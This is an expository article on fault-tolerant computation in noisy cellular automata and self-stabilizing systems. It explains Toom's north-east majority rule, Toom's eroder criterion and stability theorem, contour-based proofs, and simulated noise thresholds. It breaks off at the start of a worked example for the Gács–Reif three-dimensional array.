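# Reliable computation in cellular automata and self-stabilizing distributed systems

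## Two ways a system without a centre can survive errors

Reliable computation in cellular automata and self-stabilization in distributed systems are two branches of fault tolerance, the study of machines that keep working when their parts fail. Both concern systems of many small parts with no controller, in which each part reads the states of a few neighbours, follows a fixed program and occasionally makes an error. The question is whether the parts together can preserve information or keep running correctly when no single part could do so reliably. Mathematicians and physicists who study noisy cellular automata assume that errors are rare but never stop, while computer scientists who study self-stabilization allow any amount of damage, provided that it eventually stops.

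The problem in its modern form goes back to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave at Caltech. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) supposed that every gate of a circuit misfires with some small probability, and showed how to build a dependable circuit from such gates. Each signal travels on a bundle of many wires, and at intervals a small subcircuit, the "restoring organ", takes votes among the wires to bring a slightly corrupted bundle closer to unanimity. In the version printed in 1956, a circuit of N perfect gates becomes one of roughly N log N unreliable gates. The wires in his model never fail; they only mark which output feeds which input. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Peter Gács (1986) objected that the bundles need an intricate pattern of connections that nobody could lay out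 in three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that longer wires are more likely to fail. A uniform grid, in which every cell has the same rule and the same short links to its neighbours, removes the need for a faultless wiring diagram. The organisation that corrects errors must then be stored in the states of the cells, which are also subject to errors.

### Cells, steps and faults

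A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a finite number of states. Von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced the idea in the 1940s as a model of living systems. Each cell has a neighbourhood, a fixed list of nearby cells that usually includes the cell itself. At each time step, the same transition function determines every cell's next state from the current states of the cells in its neighbourhood.

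A simple example of a cellular automaton is a row of ten cells with the ends joined, so that the tenth cell sits next to the first. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its neighbourhood is itself and the cells on either side. Its next state is the value held by the majority of its neighbourhood. With a suitable rule and more states, a line of cells can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

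A noisy, or probabilistic, cellular automaton replaces the transition function with transition probabilities. If a cell in the voting row has the neighbourhood 0, 0, 1, its next state is 0 with probability 1 − ε and 1 with probability ε, and the cells make these random choices independently. A fault occurs when a cell takes a state at one step that the rule did not prescribe. At the next step the cell follows the rule again, until its next fault. Permanent breakdown is a different problem, which Gács conceded may matter more in practice.

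The main theorems treat the noise rate ε as an upper bound, and they don't require faults to be fully independent. In the survey *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, Gács (2023) states the condition that, for any k combinations of a cell and a moment, the probability of faults at all of them is at most εᵏ. Within that limit, the chance of a fault may vary from place to place or depend on the surrounding states. The noise may also be biased, with faults pushing cells towards one state more often than the other.

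Noise that favours one state is harder for a memory to survive than unbiased noise. *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) models noise events that hit a cell with probability p and overwrite its state with +1 or −1, with probabilities (1 + η)/2 and (1 − η)/2, where η is the bias. When η is zero, half of the overwritten cells end up in the right state by chance, so the fault rate is p/2. The paper counts a system as a robust memory only if it keeps its information over a whole region of values of p and η. The two-dimensional Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, does not qualify because, although it keeps a bit at low temperature when nothing favours either state, it loses the bit under a magnetic field, which acts like biased noise.

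Theorists usually require positive rates, meaning that every local transition has a nonzero probability, so any error can occur. This rules out trivial solutions such as an automaton whose cells never change state, which would remember its starting pattern forever.

A cell is in a wrong state if its state differs from what it would have been in a run without faults. One fault can produce many wrong states, because neighbouring cells read the wrong value and pass it on by applying the rule correctly. No design can eliminate faults, so the aim is a rule that keeps the number of wrong states small.

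So far all cells have updated synchronously, changing state together at each tick. In an asynchronous automaton, each cell updates at its own random times. Lake and Ro prefer to give each cell an independent random clock, because a common tick amounts to a noise-free signal that reaches every cell at once, however distant. Gács, in his lectures *Reliably computing cellular automata*, likewise calls synchronization over unlimited distances physically unrealistic. A shared clock is a form of central control, so a result that depends on one is less informative about systems without a centre.

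### Why one bit is the test

The basic test of such a system is whether it can remember one bit. Every cell starts at 0, or every cell starts at 1, and after the noisy automaton has run, the cells must still show which it was. A system that fails this test cannot compute either, because a computation has to store its intermediate results. Remembering one bit is also a more substantial task than it looks, since the restoring organ in von Neumann's circuits only protects one bit per bundle.

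Von Neumann worked out what happens to a single memory unit with no help. Suppose that at every cycle it flips with probability ε, and let ρₛ be the probability that it still holds the right value after s cycles. Then ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ), and the solution is

ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

The gap between the unit's probability of being right and 1/2 shrinks by the same factor every cycle. With ε = 0.01 and a correct start, that probability is 0.57 after a hundred cycles, and the unit's content has become, in von Neumann's word, irrelevant.

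Ten copies do better if something repairs them. A controller could count all ten cells after every step and reset them to the majority value, tossing a coin when the count is five to five. At ε = 0.01, this controller loses the bit only when at least five cells fault in the same step, which takes about 80 million steps on average. But the problem excludes such a controller, which would also have to be faultless itself. Each cell in the row reads only three of the ten cells. If one neighbour is at 0 and the other at 1, those values don't determine whether the cell is at the edge of a patch of errors or at the edge of the last patch of correct cells.

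A noisy automaton is ergodic if the probability of every local pattern converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting state. A starting state that the rule leaves unchanged in the absence of noise, such as all 0, is stable if there is a bound h(ε) on the probability that a given cell differs from its starting value. The bound must hold for every cell, every later time and every kind of noise within the rate ε, and it must shrink to zero as ε does. If all 0 and all 1 are both stable, the automaton cannot be ergodic at low noise, because the probability that a given cell is 0 stays above two thirds when the system starts from all 0 and below one third when it starts from all 1.

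Stability is a stronger requirement than non-ergodicity. The magnet model is not ergodic under perfectly balanced noise, but Gács points out that the slightest bias toward one state makes it ergodic. Georgii Kurdyumov proved that no general procedure can determine from the transition probabilities whether a system is ergodic, even when those probabilities are only 0, ½ and 1. Researchers have therefore had to find working rules one at a time or prove theorems about restricted classes.

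### Why size matters

Strictly speaking, no finite system passes the test. Flipping a cell's state with probability ε has the same effect as replacing it, with probability 2ε, by the result of a fair coin toss. In the row of ten cells, all ten states are therefore replaced at once with probability (2ε)¹⁰ at each step, which erases all information about the past. At ε = 0.01 this happens on average once in about 10¹⁷ steps. No rule can prevent it, because the errors occur after the rule is applied. Gács notes that, in general, n cells cannot keep a bit for longer than a time exponential in n.

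A rule's ability to preserve information can be judged by how its memory time grows as cells are added. Gács compares two runs of the same finite automaton, one from each starting state, and measures how long it takes until the chance of finding 0 in a given cell is nearly the same in both. He calls this the relaxation time. If the infinite version of the automaton is ergodic, the relaxation time has an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the system, so adding cells eventually stops helping. Under Toom's rule, a vote among three cells on a two-dimensional grid, the relaxation time is at least 2 to the power cL on a grid of side L, where c is a positive constant that depends on the noise, so doubling the side squares this lower bound.

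This is why mathematicians study infinite grids. On an infinite grid, the probability that every cell is wiped in the same step is zero, and whether a memory lasts long becomes a yes-or-no question of whether the system is ergodic. The rule's task is no easier, however, because islands of wrong cells of every finite size keep appearing. At ε = 0.01, ten particular cells in a row all fault in the same step with probability 10⁻²⁰, but on an infinite line some run of ten does so at every step. A successful rule has to shrink all the islands from the edge inwards, although, as Lake and Ro stress, a cell at the edge has no time to work out which side is the inside.

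### Rare faults for ever, or any damage once

Systems without a centre can have one of two kinds of guarantee. Noisy cellular automata can have stability, which means that faults continue indefinitely at a low rate, but at any moment each cell is probably right. In the row of ten with ε = 0.01, about a hundred faults occur in a thousand steps. A good rule would correct each one before others joined it, so at an arbitrary moment nearly all the cells would have their original value. The guarantee must eventually fail for a row this short, but it holds forever on an infinite grid with a stable starting state. The protection is only statistical, because if noise turned eight of the ten cells from 0 to 1 in one step, the rule would change the remaining two to 1 and preserve the wrong bit.

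Self-stabilization, by contrast, assumes that faults eventually stop, but that they may first corrupt the memory of every machine in the worst possible way. From any resulting state, the system must reach a legitimate state, one that counts as correct operation, and must then stay within the legitimate states. George Varghese (1992), in *Self-Stabilization by Local Checking and Correction*, described this as tolerance of "arbitrary faults that stop". The founding example is Dijkstra's token ring, a circle of machines that pass round a permission to act.

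Suppose the legitimate states for the row of ten are the two in which all cells agree. The voting rule does not always reach one of them. A block of four 1s among six 0s never changes, because each cell at the edge of the block already has a majority for its present state. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (Ponselet, 2013) uses such a frozen block to show that voting on a line does not remove islands. A cruder rule succeeds, in which one chosen cell always keeps its state and each of the others copies the cell on its left. From any of the 1,024 starting patterns, all ten cells agree after at most nine steps and continue to agree.

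The copying row cannot reliably store a bit under continuing noise. No other cell corrects the chosen cell, so it is as vulnerable as von Neumann's single memory unit, and the other nine copy its mistakes. A system can therefore be self-stabilizing without being a noise-resistant memory. The reverse is also possible. Toom's rule holds a bit against steady noise, but Lake and Ro report that when it starts from a random pattern on a finite grid, it has a fair chance of getting stuck with stripes of the minority state that run right across the system, so it does not always return to agreement.

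Recovery from arbitrary damage does not guarantee that the original value survives. In the copying row, if the damage hits the chosen cell, all ten cells end up agreeing on the wrong value, which still counts as recovery under the definition. The computer scientist Shay Kutten, in *On Time Adaptivity and Stabilization*, treats agreement and preservation of the value as separate requirements in what he calls the persistent bit problem. The machines must come to agree again after any fault, and if fewer than half of them were hit, they must agree on the original value. With ten cells, this second requirement applies when up to four are corrupted. He describes a protocol that restores the visible bits in a time proportional to the number of corrupted machines. Each machine keeps estimates of what the others originally held and takes the majority, which requires far more memory and communication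 than a cell in a simple automaton has.

The limit of one half applies to every protocol. A row of ten cells that began as all 0 and had six overwritten with 1 can be identical to a row that began as all 1 and had four overwritten with 0. Any rule that gets the second case right gets the first one wrong.

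## Toom's rule: a two-dimensional grid that keeps one bit

A majority vote among three neighbouring cells on a line leaves islands frozen in place. On a plane the obvious vote, among a cell and its four nearest neighbours, does the same. Toom's rule, which carries the name of the Russian mathematician Andrei Toom, removes islands by leaving half of the neighbours out. Each cell of a square grid holds 0 or 1. At each tick it takes the majority of three states: its own, that of the cell to its north and that of the cell to its east. If (x, y) is the cell in column x and row y, counting eastwards and northwards, then

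new state of (x, y) = majority of (x, y), (x, y + 1) and (x + 1, y).

The cells to the south and west have no influence. Faults then change some of the results, at a noise rate ε.

Toom did not invent the rule. Three other mathematicians in Moscow simulated it on a computer in 1969, along with other votes subject to random errors, and Toom heard of their work at a seminar, according to *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2026). At the time, some researchers conjectured that every automaton with positive rates is ergodic. Toom (1974), in *Nonergodic Multidimensional System of Automata*, refuted this by constructing systems on grids of more than one dimension that remember forever which of several uniform states they started in. Some authors date the paper to 1973, when the journal received it, but it was printed in 1974. It doesn't explicitly mention the north-east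 vote, though its method covers that case.

### How an island disappears

In this example, nine cells in a 3 by 3 square are wrongly at 1, all other cells are at 0, and no further faults occur. North is at the top.

```
start   1     2     3     4     5
111    110   100   000   000   000
111    111   110   100   000   000
111    111   111   110   100   000
```

At the first step only the north-eastern corner cell changes, because the cells to its north and east are both 0. Every other cell in the square has a 1 to its north or east, which together with its own 1 makes a majority. The island doesn't spread, because a cell just west of it has a 1 only to its east, and a cell just south has a 1 only to its north. Once the corner has changed, the two cells on the next diagonal also have 0s to their north and east, so they change at the second step. The island loses its outermost diagonal at each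 step, and the number of wrong cells runs 9, 8, 6, 3, 1, 0.

The same thing happens to an island of any shape. We can enclose it in a right-angled triangle, so that every wrong cell satisfies x ≥ a, y ≥ b and x + y ≤ s, and apply the rule once.

- A cell west of column a is right, and so is the cell to its north, so it stays right.
- A cell south of row b is right, and so is the cell to its east, so it stays right.
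- If a cell has x + y ≥ s, the cells to its north and east lie beyond the diagonal side and are both right, so it is right at the next step whatever it held before.

So after one step, every wrong cell satisfies x + y ≤ s − 1. The triangle's western and southern sides stay in place, and its diagonal side moves in by one. An n by n square with its south-western corner at (0, 0) starts with s = 2n − 2. After t steps its wrong cells satisfy x + y ≤ 2n − 2 − t, and since neither coordinate can be negative, none are left after 2n − 1 steps. This gives the five steps above for n = 3, and 1,999 steps for a square of a million cells.

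The rule can create new wrong cells inside the triangle. If only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are wrong, they outvote (0, 0), which becomes wrong as the other two recover. This does no lasting harm, because the new wrong cell is still inside the smaller triangle. Gács shows in *A Toom rule that increases the thickness of sets* that the rule never breaks up a connected island or joins two separate ones (cells that touch along a north-west to south-east diagonal count as connected). Each island's smallest enclosing triangle shrinks by exactly one per step, so the triangle's size determines how long the island lasts.

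On a finite grid with its opposite edges joined, some connected sets cannot be enclosed by any triangle because they contain a loop that winds all the way round. These are the stripes on which the rule can get stuck when it starts from a random pattern. In the same paper, Gács cites an earlier proof that, without noise, a set of 1s eventually vanishes if and only if none of its connected parts contains such a loop. He also studies a variant in which, after every two steps of Toom's rule, each cell at 1 spreads its state to the cells north and east of it. Islands of 1s shrink by two and then grow back by one, so they still shrink overall, but a stripe of 1s widens until it fills the grid. From any starting pattern on an n by n grid, this variant reaches all 0 or all 1 within a time proportional to n. It therefore recovers from arbitrary damage, which Toom's rule does not always do, and it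 keeps both uniform states stable, but it no longer treats 0 and 1 alike.

Gács also considers malicious faults. If their number is small compared with n, the variant still comes close to agreement in about n² steps, because that time must include a fault-free stretch long enough for it to finish. Experiments suggest that a time proportional to n is enough even with some noise, but he could not prove it, because the proof depends on the number of islands decreasing and faults can split an island that has just formed by a merger.

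### Why symmetric voting fails under biased noise

A majority vote among five cells (a cell and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west) uses more information than Toom's rule, but it cannot remove even a 2 by 2 block of wrong cells. Each cell in the block agrees with two of its neighbours, which makes three votes out of five, so the block stays forever. An n by n square of wrong cells is also permanent, because even its corner cells have three votes.

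Any shrinking has to come from the noise. Suppose an incomplete extra row of 1s lies along a straight side of an island of 1s. The next cell in that row is 0, and two of its five votes are 1, from the island behind it and the end of the incomplete row. It stays at 0 until a fault turns it to 1, and then its own vote makes three, so it stays at 1. Likewise, if a fault turns the last cell of the incomplete row to 0, it stays at 0. So each fault at the end of the row permanently lengthens or shortens it by one cell. If faults in the two directions are equally common, the ends of such rows wander at random, while the corners of the island slowly wear away. Gács reports simulations and informal arguments that a square of side n disappears in about n² steps, so its sides move in at an average speed of about 1/n.

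If the noise is slightly biased towards 1, the ends of the rows drift outwards on average, at a speed that depends on the bias and not on the size of the island. Small islands still shrink because their inward speed of 1/n exceeds this drift, but large ones grow until they cover the grid.

If all the faults are towards 1, the five-cell vote eventually loses a stored 0. Every cell belongs to a 2 by 2 block, and with independent faults at rate ε, all four cells of a given block fault at the same step with probability ε⁴. Once they are all at 1, the rule keeps them there, and no fault ever pushes them back. Every cell therefore ends up permanently at 1, even if the whole grid started at 0. At ε = 0.01, all four cells of a given block fault together about once in 100 million steps, but in practice the cells would get stuck at 1 much sooner, because blocks of 1s also grow. Lowering the noise rate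 only delays this.

Simulations by Swart and colleagues suggest that the five-cell vote keeps its bit under perfectly balanced noise if the noise rate is low, but proving this is a long-standing open problem. Swart and colleagues conjecture that under any imbalance the vote settles into a single stationary state that doesn't depend on how the grid started.

For the Ising model the balanced case is settled. Gács describes a version that runs as a cellular automaton, in which each cell holds +1 or −1 and reads its four neighbours but not itself. If their states add up to s, the cell's odds of becoming +1 rather than −1 are 1 to εˢ. At ε = 0.1, three neighbours at +1 and one at −1 give s = 2 and odds of 100 to 1 in favour of +1, while a two-two split gives even odds. For small ε this automaton has more than one stationary state. It is as sensitive to bias as the five-cell vote because, in both,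 the sides of a large island hold their position only when neither state is favoured.

Both systems are so delicate because of their symmetry. Rotating a straight edge between a region of 1s and a region of 0s by 180 degrees swaps the two regions. If the rule treats opposite directions alike and also treats 0 and 1 alike, neither side has an advantage, so the edge cannot move. The rule therefore barely moves the nearly straight sides of a large island, and a small bias in the noise can determine which way they go.

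Toom's neighbourhood does not have this symmetry. A diagonal edge running from north-west to south-east travels south-west at one cell per step, regardless of which state is on which side. The diagonal side of the enclosing triangle therefore moves inwards at the same speed whatever the island's size. Noise biased towards the island's state works against this shrinking. A fault just west of an island's western side survives, because the cell and its eastern neighbour are now both at 1. At each later step the next cell down also becomes 1, so one fault adds a strip along the rest of the side below it. But the speed of this outward growth goes to zero with the noise rate, while the diagonal side keeps moving inwards at close to one cell per step. In a simulation that Gács shows, an island of 1s under Toom's rule keeps shrinking even though 4% of the updates are faults and every fault is towards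 1.

However, all the cells have to share the same direction. Swart and colleagues consider cells that choose at random, at every step, among four versions of the rule, facing north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east. Each version on its own removes islands. They conjecture that the mixture is unstable if opposite directions are equally likely, and stable otherwise. A direction-dependent rule need not favour one direction overall. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2025) proves that one such rule is stable. It runs on a triangular lattice, where each cell has six neighbours, and uses three of them at 120 degrees to one another. At each step a cell takes the majority of itself and two of those three, chosen at random. The rule is unchanged by a 120-degree rotation but not by a 180-degree one.

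### A test for eroders

Toom (1976) found a way to tell from the rule alone whether a monotone rule with two states removes every island. The method, published in *Monotonic Binary Cellular Automata*, works in a grid of any dimension.

Suppose that 0 is the right state and the islands consist of 1s. A null set is a set of cells in the neighbourhood that can force the result 0 on their own: if they are all at 0, the new state is 0 whatever the others hold. Only the minimal null sets matter, those that stop being null sets if any cell is left out. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, so for two points it is the segment between them. Toom's criterion is that **a monotone rule is an eroder if and only if the convex hulls of its null sets have no point in common.**

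Under Toom's rule any two of the three cells form a majority. With the cell itself at (0, 0), the minimal null sets are {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, {(0, 0), (0, 1)} and {(1, 0), (0, 1)}. Their hulls are the three sides of a triangle. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three, so the rule is an eroder. (The list printed in Gács's survey has {(1, 0), (1, 1)} in place of the last pair. This must be a misprint, since (1, 1) is not in the neighbourhood.)

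For the five-cell vote, the minimal null sets are the ten groups of three cells. A group that includes the centre has the centre in its hull. Any other group consists of three of the four outer cells, so it contains either north and south or east and west, and the segment between those two cells passes through the centre. All ten hulls share the centre, so the rule is not an eroder, as the frozen block already showed. Three-cell majority on a line is not an eroder either. Its minimal null sets are {−1, 0}, {0, 1} and {−1, 1}, and their hulls are intervals that all contain 0.

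The common point need not be a cell. In an example from Gács, a cell becomes 1 if at least one of itself and its north-eastern neighbour is 1, and at least one of its northern and eastern neighbours is 1. The minimal null sets, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, have no cell in common, but their hulls are the two diagonals of a unit square and cross at (½, ½). So the rule is not an eroder. Under this rule, a 2 by 2 block of 1s becomes a five-cell plus sign after one step, and after another it is a 2 by 2 block again, one cell further south and one cell further west. This cycle repeats for ever, moving the pattern at an average of half a cell per step both south and west.

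This example also shows what the common point means. Call it v, and consider a straight edge of an island, with 0s outside it. A cell can become 0 only if some null set around it is entirely 0. If a null set lies on one side of a line, so does its hull, which contains v. The edge can therefore advance into the island by at most a shift of −v per step, whichever way it faces. The opposite sides of a large island then move together, so the island can drift without getting narrower. (A finite island also has corners, which need a more careful argument.) If there is no common point, at most three null sets are needed to show this on a plane, and they supply the sides of a shrinking shape, as the three pairs of cells do for Toom's rule.

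Swart and colleagues describe an equivalent test, which they credit to Ponselet. It uses a few directions, represented by arrows that add up to zero, and the speed at which the right state pushes back a straight edge of wrong cells facing each direction. A rule is an eroder exactly when some choice of directions makes the sum of these speeds positive. For Toom's rule, the directions west, south and north-east give speeds of 0, 0 and 1.

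A criterion this simple is unusual for cellular automata, since no algorithm exists for most general questions about them. If rules need not be monotone, no algorithm can decide whether a given rule is an eroder, even on a line. Gács mentions a proof by Leonid Mityushin and Toom that no algorithm can decide, for every monotone two-state rule on a line, whether it will erase an island of two adjacent 1s. Yet the null sets determine whether such a rule erases all islands.

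To keep a bit, a rule must remove islands of 1s when the grid started from 0 and islands of 0s when it started from 1. This means that both the rule and its dual, which is the same rule with the two states swapped throughout, must be eroders. Toom's rule is its own dual because a majority vote treats the two states the same way. A rule that sets a cell to 1 if it already was 1, or if its northern and eastern neighbours both are, erases every island of 0s. But under this rule a cell at 1 stays at 1 forever, so the rule cannot erase even a single wrong 1, and it protects a stored 1 but not a stored 0. On a line, no monotone two-state rule removes both kinds of island, so memories there need other methods.

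### The stability theorem

An eroder clears up an island if no new faults occur, but under steady noise, new faults land on and around every island while it shrinks. Toom's stability theorem shows that every monotone two-state eroder is still stable at low noise, meaning that if all cells start in the right state, each of them is probably right at any later time. Conversely, if such a rule is not an eroder, noise in which every fault pushes towards the wrong state wipes out the right state completely at any rate above zero. As Lake and Ro put it for memories, a monotone rule is robust under synchronous updating if it and its dual are both eroders. Asynchronous updating needs separate arguments. The theorem appeared in Russian in 1978 and in English in 1980, according to a bibliography that Toom compiled for a course, which explains why other authors give both years.

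The theorem asks very little of the noise. It needs only the limit on joint faults given earlier, which for any finite set S of combinations of a cell and a moment reads

Prob(all of S faulty) ≤ ε^|S|,

where |S| is the number of combinations in S. Independent faults satisfy this, but so do many others. Suppose that each cell at each step is vulnerable with probability ε, independently of the rest, and that an adversary who can see the whole grid, past and future, then decides which of the vulnerable cells to corrupt and how. The faults are always among the vulnerable cells, so the condition holds, and the grid keeps its bit against this adversary too if ε is small enough.

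The condition excludes a common cause that strikes many cells together. If a power cut corrupts a particular 10 by 10 block with probability 0.0001 per step, the condition requires ε¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.0001, so ε has to be at least 0.91. The theorem guarantees nothing for ε that large, even though each cell in the block faults only once in 10,000 steps on average. In effect, the condition requires the probability of simultaneous faults to fall exponentially with the number of cells involved.

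Permanent defects also violate it, because a cell that is broken now is certain to be broken at the next step. Swart and colleagues discuss a separate criterion for such defects, proved by Ivailo Hartarsky and Szabó, which assumes that some cells are permanently stuck at the wrong state and that no other faults occur. Toom's rule meets this criterion, as a direct argument shows. Suppose that the right state is 1 and that a few cells are stuck at 0. Take a working cell from which an endless path leads north and east through working cells only. Each cell on the path takes a majority vote that includes itself and the next cell on the path, both at 1, so the whole path stays at 1. When stuck cells are rare, almost every working cell has such a path. Not every eroder withstands permanent defects. A majority vote among the cells to the north, south and west is an eroder, so it withstands passing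 faults, but stuck cells at any density eventually make it fail.

The theorem fails for rules with more than two states. Toom found monotone rules on a line, with three ordered states, that remove every island but are not stable. A later example by Moisés de Menezes and Toom, on a plane, also has three states and removes every island, but the time it needs for some islands grows with the square of their size, and it becomes ergodic under noise in one direction. The symmetric votes have the same weakness, since the inward speed drops as the island grows. Gács and Ilkka Törmä have since characterised the stable rules of this kind on a line, but the question is open for planes and higher dimensions.

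### Tracing a wrong cell back to its faults

A shrinking triangle does not prove stability, because a large island picks up many faults along its long boundary at every step and can meet other islands as it shrinks. Toom's proof starts from one wrong cell and traces it back to the earlier faults that caused it. It then shows that there are few enough ways for this to happen that their total probability is small. Physicists call this a contour argument or a Peierls argument.

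Start the grid with every cell at 0 and suppose that some cell is at 1 at a later time, although it has not just faulted. At least two of the three cells that it read were then wrong one step earlier. So any two of the three include a wrong one, and one can follow three trails back in time from the wrong cell:

- The column trail always moves to a wrong cell among the cell itself and its northern neighbour, so it never leaves its column.
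- The row trail always moves to a wrong cell among the cell itself and its eastern neighbour, so it never leaves its row.
- The diagonal trail always moves to a wrong cell among the northern and eastern neighbours, so x + y goes up by one at every step.

Each trail ends when it reaches a fault, and it must reach one because there were no wrong cells at the start. The three trails cannot all end at the same fault, because that fault would have to be in the same column and row as the wrong cell but on a diagonal further out. So a single fault can never produce a wrong cell later on. The trails also get further apart the further back they go, so old faults can cause a present error only if there were enough of them to cover a wide area.

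To make "enough" precise, Swart and colleagues, in a reworking of Toom's original proof, join the trails into a network. They prove that behind every wrong cell there is a network in which trails begin in threes, one of each kind, and end in threes at faults. If the network ends at n different faults, it has n starting points, the wrong cell and n − 1 others. A position (x, y) scores −x on a column trail, −y on a row trail and x + y on a diagonal trail. Where three trails begin or end together, their scores add up to zero, so the changes in score over the whole network must also add up to zero. An ordinary step adds 1 on a diagonal trail and 0 on the others. Only the first steps out of the n − 1 extra starting points, where the trails may go to any of the three cells, can lower the score, by at most 2 in total for each extra starting point. The diagonal trails can therefore take no more than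 2(n − 1) ordinary steps in total. Since all three kinds of trail go back in time at the same rate between the same points, this also limits the length of the others, so a network with few faults must be small.

The rest is counting. Each step of a trail has only a few options, so the number of networks with n faults behind a given cell is at most Kⁿ for some constant K. Each network requires n particular faults, and by the fault condition the probability of those is at most εⁿ. The probability that the cell is wrong is then at most

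Kε + (Kε)² + (Kε)³ + … = Kε / (1 − Kε),

provided that Kε is less than 1. This is small when ε is small, and the age of the grid does not appear in it. Nor does the bias of the noise, because the count only asks whether a fault occurred at each of the n places.

Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, gives a variant with explicit numbers. His networks are trees, and he proves that a tree with n faults has at most 4(n − 1) connections. If each point in space and time has at most r possible connections, there are at most 2r(2r²)ᵏ trees with k connections from a given point. Adding up as before, the probability of a wrong cell is at most

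2rε × (1 + 16r⁸ε + (16r⁸ε)² + …),

which is below 4rε as long as 16r⁸ε is less than ½. He applies this to a three-dimensional array that runs Toom's rule in each of its planes, for which r = 24. Below a noise rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, a cell in this array is at most 96 times as likely to be wrong as it is to fault.

The theorem has other proofs. Ponselet lists one by Maury Bramson and Lawrence Gray that looks at the grid on larger and larger scales, and one by Gács and John Reif that sorts faults by how isolated they are. Isolated faults disappear before others come near them, so one can remove them from consideration, then remove the small clusters that are now isolated, and so on with larger clusters. Gács finds this method more intuitive than counting trees because it follows the shrinking triangles directly, but it gives worse estimates.

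### How much noise the rule survives

A proof that some small noise rate is safe may give little information about which rates are safe in practice. The proved bounds are far below what simulations show, and they apply to different systems and kinds of noise. In the models of Swart and colleagues, each cell follows its rule at each step, except that with probability p it becomes 0 instead. The grid starts with every cell at 1, and the critical noise is the value of p above which the 1s die out completely.

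| Automaton | Noise | Proved safe up to | Critical value in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toom's rule | forces cells to 0 | 1/12,000, about 8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.053 |
| 1 if already 1, or if north and east are both 1 | forces cells to 0 | 1/64, about 0.016 | about 0.105 |
| Random choice of three votes, triangular lattice | forces cells to 0 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ | about 0.031 |
| Three-dimensional array | any faults at rate ε | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | none reported |

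The bound of 1/12,000 for Toom's rule comes from the 2025 paper by Swart and colleagues. Their earlier bound, from a careful analysis of Toom's own method, was 3⁻²¹, or about 10⁻¹⁰. As far as they know, Toom never calculated one himself. The new bound is nearly a million times higher, but still about 600 times lower than the simulated value.

Most of the gap is due to the method. One wrong cell can have a great many overlapping explanations, but the sum over networks adds up the probabilities of all possible explanations as if no two ever held at once. Swart and colleagues point out that a network may also be present when the cell is right. The bound for the rule in the second row of the table is much tighter, about seven times below the simulated value, because two opposite directions are enough to show that the rule is an eroder. The networks then reduce to simple loops, of which there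 are fewer.

Simulations that start the grid at all 1 and wait for it to collapse tend to overestimate the critical noise rate, because even above that rate the grid can stay almost entirely at 1 for a very long time, until an island large enough to grow happens to form. Swart and colleagues avoided this wait by measuring how fast straight edges move at different noise rates. Gács mentions in his survey simulations that suggest the rule is safe up to 0.06, but he doesn't specify the noise. For noise that only pushes cells towards 0, 0.053 is probably the better guide. This is also the hardest case for a grid that starts at all 1, since under a monotone rule additional faults towards 1 can only help the grid stay there. In simulations, the share of 1s appears to drop suddenly to zero at the critical value of p rather than fade gradually as p approaches it, but nobody has proved that either.

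## The Gács–Reif array: a three-dimensional grid that computes

Toom's rule can only store a bit. A computer also has to change what it stores at every step, and a wrong value does more damage in a computer than in a memory because later operations use it to compute more wrong values. In one example, each cell in a row becomes 1 if it and its right-hand neighbour differ, and 0 if they agree. If one cell faults, that cell and the one to its left are both wrong a step later. In a row of any length, the cell t places to the left is wrong t steps after the fault.

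Running two such rows and comparing them occasionally does not help because, as Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, both copies will probably have faulted between comparisons. The correction has to be part of the rule that every cell follows at every step.

In 1984 the computer scientist John Reif noticed that Toom's rule could supply this correction if the copies of a symbol filled a plane and the computation ran across the planes. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) develops the idea. It starts from a row of cells that can carry out any computation. Such rows exist because a row can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. Each cell holds one symbol of the tape, and the cell at the head's position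 also records the machine's internal state. The head moves at most one place per step, so each cell only needs to see its neighbours. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program written on the tape. The program is then part of the row's starting state, so changing it does not change the rule.

The array replaces each cell of the row with a whole plane of copies. At every moment, every cell in plane i should hold whatever cell i of the row would hold in a fault-free run.

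### One update

Let (x, y, i) be the cell in column x and row y of plane i, and let f be the rule of the original row, which takes a cell's left neighbour, the cell and its right neighbour. Each tick has three steps, which happen in order.

1. Toom's rule works inside each plane. The voted value v(x, y, i) is the majority of the cell (x, y, i) and its northern and eastern neighbours in the same plane.
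2. The computing rule works along each line that crosses the planes: the new state of (x, y, i) is f(v(x, y, i − 1), v(x, y, i), v(x, y, i + 1)).
3. Noise replaces some of the results, at a noise rate ε.

Cells of the original row may have more than two states, so three voters can all disagree, and any fixed rule for breaking the tie works. Each cell computes its new state directly from the states of nine cells, three in its own plane and three in each adjacent plane. The vote and the computation are therefore a single transition, and no fault can occur between them. The 1988 paper uses a vote among the cells to the north, south-east and south-west, which simplifies some proofs, but the north-east version behaves the same way.

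When no faults occur, all the cells in a plane agree, so the vote changes nothing. Every line then carries out the original computation at one step per tick. The reliable machine is therefore no slower than the unreliable one, which is why the paper's title includes "real-time".

The computing part can also be two-dimensional. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2007) describes a four-dimensional version that uses two dimensions to run Conway's Game of Life, a two-state automaton that can simulate any Turing machine, and the other two to run Toom's rule.

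### How the array removes an error that has spread

Suppose f is the rule from the start of this section, which compares a cell with its right-hand neighbour. A single fault does not harm the other cells. At the next tick, the wrong cell takes part in its own vote and those of the cells to its south and west. It is outvoted in all three, so the computing rule never uses its wrong value.

A cluster of faults gets further. In this example, six cells in plane 5 are wrong and no more faults occur. An x marks a wrong cell, a dot marks a correct one, and north is at the top.

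```
          plane 3   plane 4   plane 5
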